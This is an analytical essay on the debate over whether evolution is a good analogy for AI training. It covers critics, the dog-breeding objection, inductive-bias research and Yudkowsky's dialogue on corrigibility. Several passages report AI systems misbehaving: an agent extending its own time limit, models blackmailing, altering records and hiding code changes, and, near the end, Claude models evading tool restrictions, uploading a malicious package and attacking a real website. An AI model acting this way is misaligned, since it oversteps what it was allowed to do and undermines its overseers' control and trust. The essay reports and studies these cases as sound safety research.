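- *AIs already behave better in training than animals do by evolution's standard.* Harms finds the comparison unfair, since animals live in much messier environments, and adds that a high score may not measure what we want.

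To show how hard foresight is, Harms imagines a human mind copied into a computer, which then edits itself until all it wants is to make money as an accountant. Harms claims that approximately none of a language model's training prepares it to deal with such a being, just as nothing in our ancestors' lives prepared them for condoms. The comparison is too strong, because language models are trained on plenty of fiction and philosophy about uploaded minds, while our ancestors had no descriptions of condoms to learn from. Training on these texts may not give a model the right motives towards an uploaded mind, but it does make the case less new.

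Harms also says that the book is an introduction, and that a non-expert who finishes it as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares is probably making an error, since their pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and not finding any. That is a sensible view of a short popular book, but it concedes a good deal to the critics who say the book does not justify its title.

MacAskill's answer to Bensinger is close to that criticism. He writes that none of Bensinger's responses supports the claim that alignment is so hard that an AI takeover is overwhelmingly likely, and he does not go back over the differences between evolution and training. He puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 1 to 10 per cent and favours many measures at once, including ways to slow AI development down. Much of the rest of the exchange clears up Bensinger's misreading of him as advocating a race to superintelligence.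 Another commenter, Oliver Habryka, suggested that Bensinger had misread him, and Bensinger added a note to his post apologising if so. MacAskill later replied that he did not want such a race.

### Mowshowitz's review and roundups

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, recommended the book but added "probably" to its title. In his review's version of the analogy, developers want Y, train for X as an approximation of it, and get drives that add up to X in the training environment but may not do so elsewhere.

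He goes further than Gillen, because he thinks a sufficiently capable system that efficiently maximised X would almost always end badly, even if training produced no complications. If that is right, the differences between evolution and gradient descent hardly matter. But he has to assume the AI will maximise something, and the evolution analogy gives little support for that. Humans are the analogy's only example of a mind with broad control over its surroundings, and most humans balance many drives without maximising any of them.

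Mowshowitz's two roundups of other people's reviews add little about the analogy. In *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies* (2025), he answers Robin Hanson's objection that we can surely predict something about a mind from its past training by saying that the book never claimed otherwise. That is strictly true, but Yudkowsky and Soares do call a mature AI's preferences "practically impossible to predict", which is close to Hanson's reading. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Mowshowitz gives MacAskill's points about evolution a single sentence, saying that the book and many other writers have already answered them, but he doesn't repeat any of the answers.

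### The charge that the analogy stands in for evidence

Barnett and colleagues object to the whole method. By their count, the chapter meant to show why AIs will want the wrong things contains a fictional dialogue of roughly 800 words, more than 1,400 words about an invented AI company, and effectively no empirical research showing that current methods produce alien motives. They don't expect Yudkowsky and Soares to produce an unfriendly superintelligence as proof, but they think a theory of AI training should make predictions about existing AIs, and they consider it unfalsifiable if it makes none.

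Barnett and colleagues particularly object to how the supplement treats friendly behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares write there that a chatbot's friendly statements are weak evidence about its goals, because developers trained it repeatedly until it made them. Barnett and colleagues reply that we could dismiss anyone's good behaviour in this way. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but we don't take that idea seriously without specific evidence.

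Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the cookie example leaves out the training. If an employer had spent months rewarding the colleague for bringing cookies, we would learn much less about the colleague's generosity from the cookies. They can also fairly treat misbehaviour as more informative than friendliness, since developers usually train against it. But the misbehaviour they list, from blackmail in tests to chatbots that encourage delusions, shows only that developers have imperfect control. It supports the claim that the link between training and wants is complicated, but does not show that a mature AI's wants are vanishingly unlikely to match ours.

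The most detailed reply to the essay is a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary by a LessWrong user who signs as S.K. Barnett and colleagues had argued that if the theory were true, we should already be catching AIs plotting to kill everyone. S.K. answers that no current model could take over or survive without people, so it would gain nothing by trying.

Harms gives Bentham's Bulldog a similar answer and adds a prediction. Thoughts of takeover cannot lead to anything during training, so training does not reward them, and we should not expect to find them in a model's written reasoning yet. We should find smaller attempts to gain resources or avoid being shut down. Harms says we already do, and cites an "AI Scientist" from the company Sakana that altered its environment to give itself more time. This prediction makes the theory at least partly testable. But Harms also expects the first real thoughts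 of takeover to sound harmless, such as a wish to reach more people in order to help them, and it is hard to say what observation would count against that.

S.K. also offers a better example of an alien drive than blackmail: the obsession with spirals that OpenAI's GPT-4o and some Claude models developed. It is hard to see why anyone would have trained for this. But another of S.K.'s examples favours the critics, because the model behaved roughly as one would expect from its training. In tests by Tim Hua in August 2025, the model least likely to induce psychosis was Kimi K2, whose developers had trained it on tasks with checkable answers and on criticism of its own work, not on flattering people.

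Barnett and colleagues think the history of language models already shows that patching works. OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, observed problems and fixed them. Bensinger would call many of those fixes shallow. Researchers can test this on current models by checking whether a fix made in one language or type of task holds in others.

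## Whether deliberate training is more like breeding animals

The selective breeding objection is that training is more like breeding dogs than like natural selection, because dog breeders also change minds by selection but decide what to select for. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of language models on human ratings, raised it in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He called natural selection a relatively weak analogy because developers can shape training deliberately, and he thought animal breeding suggested a "much more tentative conclusion". If people bred humans to be friendly and corrigible (willing to accept correction), he expected them to get friendly and corrigible humans, at least across the range of behaviour we see today. He thought the programme might break down only at abilities far beyond ours if the smartest of the friendly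 humans ran it carefully throughout.

Christiano still thinks powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity. He also accepts that a sufficiently capable AI could do well in training with almost any motive, because doing well preserves its influence. Dogs can't use this strategy because they don't understand what the breeder is selecting for.

Zack M. Davis, a LessWrong writer, pressed MIRI on this objection after the book came out. Davis wrote that if Christiano is right, it is a huge blow to the book's argument, and found no reply in the supplement to chapter 4. Davis largely shares the book's fears and donated $1,000 to MIRI.

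A later LessWrong post develops the comparison with dogs. Breeders choose the environment their animals must do well in, just as developers choose a model's training text and the tasks they reward. Over some ten thousand years, dogs have come to release oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, when they see human faces, and they have lower levels of stress hormones than wolves. Most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked, and most of the exceptions were bred for aggression. The author thinks gradient descent should work even better, because it gives finer control and because a language model, unlike a dog's genome, can represent what people want from it.

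But dogs have always lived with people far more capable than they are. We don't know what dogs would do if they had more power than their owners, and the author concedes that superintelligent dogs might replace us with owners they liked better.

### Tigers and pugs

Duncan Sabien, a MIRI staff member who is not a technical researcher, answered Davis. Sabien said that the answer was a personal view and that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had seen it, and guessed that both would be lukewarm about it.

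Sabien's main example is the tiger. Tigers are bright orange, but deer and other prey can hardly tell orange from green. Selection hid tigers from deer but left them conspicuous to humans, because how they looked to humans had no effect on the process. Sabien expects AI to respond similarly to the pressures developers apply, and to be free to vary in every respect developers don't think to check.

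Another commenter pointed out that selection completely succeeded at what it was selecting for, since deer don't see the tiger. By analogy, developers would get the behaviour they care about, along with some oddities they don't care about. The commenter expected Sabien to reply that developers will miss some traits that turn out to matter. Davis asked what they would matter for. Chatbots have already led people to use the word "delve" more often, an unintended effect that does little harm.

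Sabien also argues that breeders have an advantage over AI developers because they start from a known animal. A dog's descendants vary in fairly predictable ways, and a breeder can change them only gradually and within limits. Even so, breeders who wanted pugs and bulldogs could not get them without breathing problems. Sabien thinks AI will have many more ways to go wrong, because developers understand so little of what they start with.

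To support the book's argument, Sabien needs an example of a trait that is both harmful and hidden, and neither animal quite fits. The tiger's colour is hidden from its prey, but it doesn't spoil the camouflage. The pug's breathing trouble is harmful, but owners can hear it, and breeders accepted it because they wanted a flat face. The pug is more like a chatbot that flatters its users, because companies can see the flattery but also profit from what causes it.

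Davis thinks gradient descent gives developers more control than breeding does, since they can specify billions of examples of the outputs they want. Nobody could breed a dog to speak English as well as a language model does.

### Many designs that pass the same tests

Sabien relied on an earlier essay with a diagram in which a few lines represent the tests and a black shape represents the AI. The developers have one shape in mind, but many others fit between the lines equally well. On this view, training and testing cannot distinguish a system that wants X from one that wants Y and does X because doing so is useful during training.

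For example, suppose a machine turns a number x into a number y, and its developers test it at 1, 2 and 3, where the correct answers are also 1, 2 and 3. The rule y = x passes, and so does y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) for any value of c, because the added term is zero at all three tests. At x = 10, the first rule gives 10, while the second with c = 1 gives 514.

Davis accepts that many rules pass, but objects that gradient descent has an inductive bias, a tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. In neural networks, this bias favours simple functions. Many settings of the parameters can compute the same function. Simple functions need fewer of the parameters, or still work when some of them are inexact, so they take up larger regions of low error and training finds them more easily. In the example, training would probably find y = x. Davis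 therefore thinks a defender of the book has to explain why the *simplest* function that fits the data would be dangerous, rather than just count the functions that fit.

Chapter 4 suggests that an AI's preferences might be so chaotic that training it twice would give different results. Davis thinks research has shown that deep learning is much more regular than this, and cites two studies.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, trained image-recognition networks from different random starting points. They then used a method that chemists use to find the easiest route between two states of a molecule, and found paths from one trained network to another along which the error stayed almost as low as at the ends. Davis takes this as evidence that separate training runs do not end up in isolated valleys with wildly different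 behaviour.

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, described each input to a network by how similar its internal representation was to those of a fixed set of reference inputs. These descriptions largely matched across separately trained networks. The researchers could also join the first part of one network to the last part of another, and the combination worked without further training.

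The first study supports Davis less than it seems to. In the algebra example, c can rise from 0 to 1 without causing an error on any test, while the answer for an input of 10 rises from 10 to 514. A path of low error can therefore connect systems that behave very differently outside the training distribution.

Later research found such differences in real networks. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random elements of training. They all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on ordinary test sentences, but on questions like whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja,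 Bansal and colleagues found that models trained on similar tasks fell into separate clusters, and that models with weights on the straight line between two clusters had high error. One cluster relied mostly on which words the sentences contained, and another used clues from their grammar.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) strengthens the second study. It found that as language models improve, their representations grow more like those of vision models. But two models can share a concept of what is good for the user and still use it differently.

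Sabien is therefore right that systems with nearly the same test results can behave very differently elsewhere. Davis is also right that the alternatives are not arbitrary, since the BERT models learned a few simple shortcuts that researchers could identify and test for.

### Whether the simplest function is safe

One of Sabien's colleagues at MIRI, a former reliability engineer, answered that a bias towards simple functions does not make those functions safe. The colleague thought Davis's papers might show that AIs will be efficient, but saw nothing in the papers to show that AIs will be nice.

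The algebra example can show this too. Suppose the developers want the output to equal the input up to 5 and then stay at 5. The rule y = x still passes every test and is still the simplest. Choosing the simplest rule therefore rules out 514 as the output at x = 10, but it gives 10 instead of the 5 they wanted.

The simplest pattern in the data may also be one that people cannot see. Davis mentions a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues on images that look normal to people but fool image-recognition networks. They found that the networks often rely on faint patterns that help predict the correct label but mean nothing to a human.

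Davis thinks we can still learn a lot about a model from its data. Pretraining teaches it to continue human text, and Davis considers current language models fairly safe for the same reason that internet text is. Developers then train a second model to predict human ratings, and use its predictions to make some kinds of answer more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Davis argues that this would not work if the outcome of training were really unpredictable, yet companies make money from it every day.

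Davis does not extend this reassurance to future systems. Once AIs train other AIs on AI-written text faster than people can check it, a mistake in what developers reward could eventually be fatal. The colleague asked whether most AI companies weren't already planning to do this. Davis answered that this danger is different from the one in chapter 4. Developers might reward the wrong thing and the AI might learn exactly that, which might kill people as surely as an AI with unpredictable wants would. The explanation still matters, because anyone drafting a treaty needs to know which techniques are dangerous.

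By the end, both sides agreed that nobody knows how to choose training data that would make a superintelligence safe. Sabien had become slightly less confident in the essay, and planned in future to separate its claim that we don't know which tests to set from its claim that even perfect tests would not be enough. Davis accepted that a more careful counting argument might work. They still disagreed about how much the bias towards simplicity should reassure us. Sabien argued that, as in computer security, the burden of proof is on anyone who says that developers have constrained every trait that matters. That is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to build a superintelligence, but failing to meet it doesn't make disaster nearly certain.

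Breeding fits Davis's account of the danger better than natural selection does, because breeders usually get the traits they select for, along with consequences they had not thought about.

### "On Fleshling Safety"

Yudkowsky returned to the question in October 2025 with "On Fleshling Safety", a dialogue of about 23,000 words that he recommends reading as nonfiction in a fictional frame. Two intelligent machines, Klurl and Trapaucius, are flying to Earth, where Trapaucius seeded life long ago. On a visit 20,000 years earlier, Trapaucius saw human children obeying their parents. Machines build their children to be "korrigible", meaning that they accept their makers' corrections, and Trapaucius assumes that humans are the same. Trapaucius therefore expects humans to obey their ultimate ancestor, change their desires on request and hand over their precious metals.

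Klurl replies that many other mental designs would also make children obey their parents some of the time, for instance a mixture of love, imitation and respect. These would not lead adults to obey a machine that arrived in a spaceship. Trapaucius objects that selection isn't random and would favour korrigibility. Klurl agrees, but asks whether selection favours it strongly enough. If selection favours korrigibility by ten to one over each rival design, and there are a thousand rivals, korrigibility's chance is 10 in 1,010, or about 1 per cent. With only ten rivals and odds of a trillion to one over each, korrigibility would be almost certain.

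This argument is better than counting designs because it allows for an inductive bias and depends on how strong that bias is. But the numbers are invented, and Davis argues that we can measure the bias in real networks.

Klurl also warns against trusting one's intuition about what is simple. Korrigibility seems simple to Trapaucius because machines have a word for it and the code to carry it out, but natural selection has neither. The warning applies less well to language models because they already have a concept of helpfulness when developers begin to reward it.

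In one of Klurl's examples, experimenters wanted to see whether animals would evolve to limit their own numbers, so they bred from the populations that grew most slowly. Growth did slow, partly because some groups became less fertile, but also because animals began to eat one another's young, which nobody would have asked for. The story resembles real experiments that the biologist Michael Wade ran on flour beetles in the 1970s. It is probably better evidence for Sabien's side than either the tiger or the pug, though the experimenters could see what had happened.

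Trapaucius objects that, by Klurl's logic, the planets might be following any of a million laws other than gravity and should fly off into space. Klurl answers that the planets follow one law very exactly, and that there are not a million equally simple laws that fit past observations as well but predict something different. Human obedience, by contrast, is only occasional and fits many explanations.

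One reader thought Trapaucius gave up on this comparison too soon. Newton's law of gravity is only an approximation, yet it was accurate enough to land people on the Moon. Similarly, people who trust Claude to follow instructions think that Anthropic's training picked out a concept the model already had, and that this concept carries over to new situations well enough for their purposes. They need not think that every mind is naturally obedient. This describes the critics' view fairly, but Trapaucius never puts it forward. However, physicists can calculate how far off Newton's law will be on a trip to the Moon, and nobody can yet do this for a model's obedience.

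Other readers objected to the use of fiction. One thought the argument looked stronger than it is because Yudkowsky wrote the story so that Klurl's guesses about humans turn out to be right. A defender replied that Klurl never claims to know what humans are like and only accuses Trapaucius of overconfidence. Yudkowsky explained in the comments that he was writing for people who think training an AI gives it a reason to have the motives they want.

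The dialogue leaves most of the breeding objection unanswered, because Trapaucius started life on Earth and left, rather than breeding humans for obedience. As one commenter noted, people will put vastly more effort into aligning AI than the two machines put into humans.

### How trained behaviour held up in 2026

Companies now run AI agents in so many settings that they have begun to see how the agents behave in situations nobody planned for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of unintended behaviour by Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged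 the effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in incidents it had reported in July and September.

The September incidents are better evidence about new situations, because a mistake created one. Anthropic was testing whether its models could carry out cyberattacks and had told them they were in a simulation without internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

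If a model believes its developers when they tell it that it is in a simulation, its actions don't reveal much about its motives. Anthropic therefore edited one of the transcripts to make it clearer that the situation was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. However, the models kept to their assigned exercise in every incident, tried to stop in some, and never tried to hide the evidence.

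These results fit Davis's account better than the book's stronger claims. Developers reward models for completing tasks, and the models kept working on their tasks when they should have stopped, which we can explain without strange or unpredictable wants. But developers also train models to avoid harming people, and in these cases that training was not strong enough. This supports the more modest claim that good behaviour in training may not carry over.

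Research on deliberate misbehaviour has had similarly mixed results. In earlier experiments, models resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but newer case studies include agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human to act for them. This pattern would be familiar to breeders, since the trait under selection improved while related faults appeared where nobody was selecting against them. The researchers found those faults in agents still weak enough for people to catch, and they hope developers will now measure and correct them.
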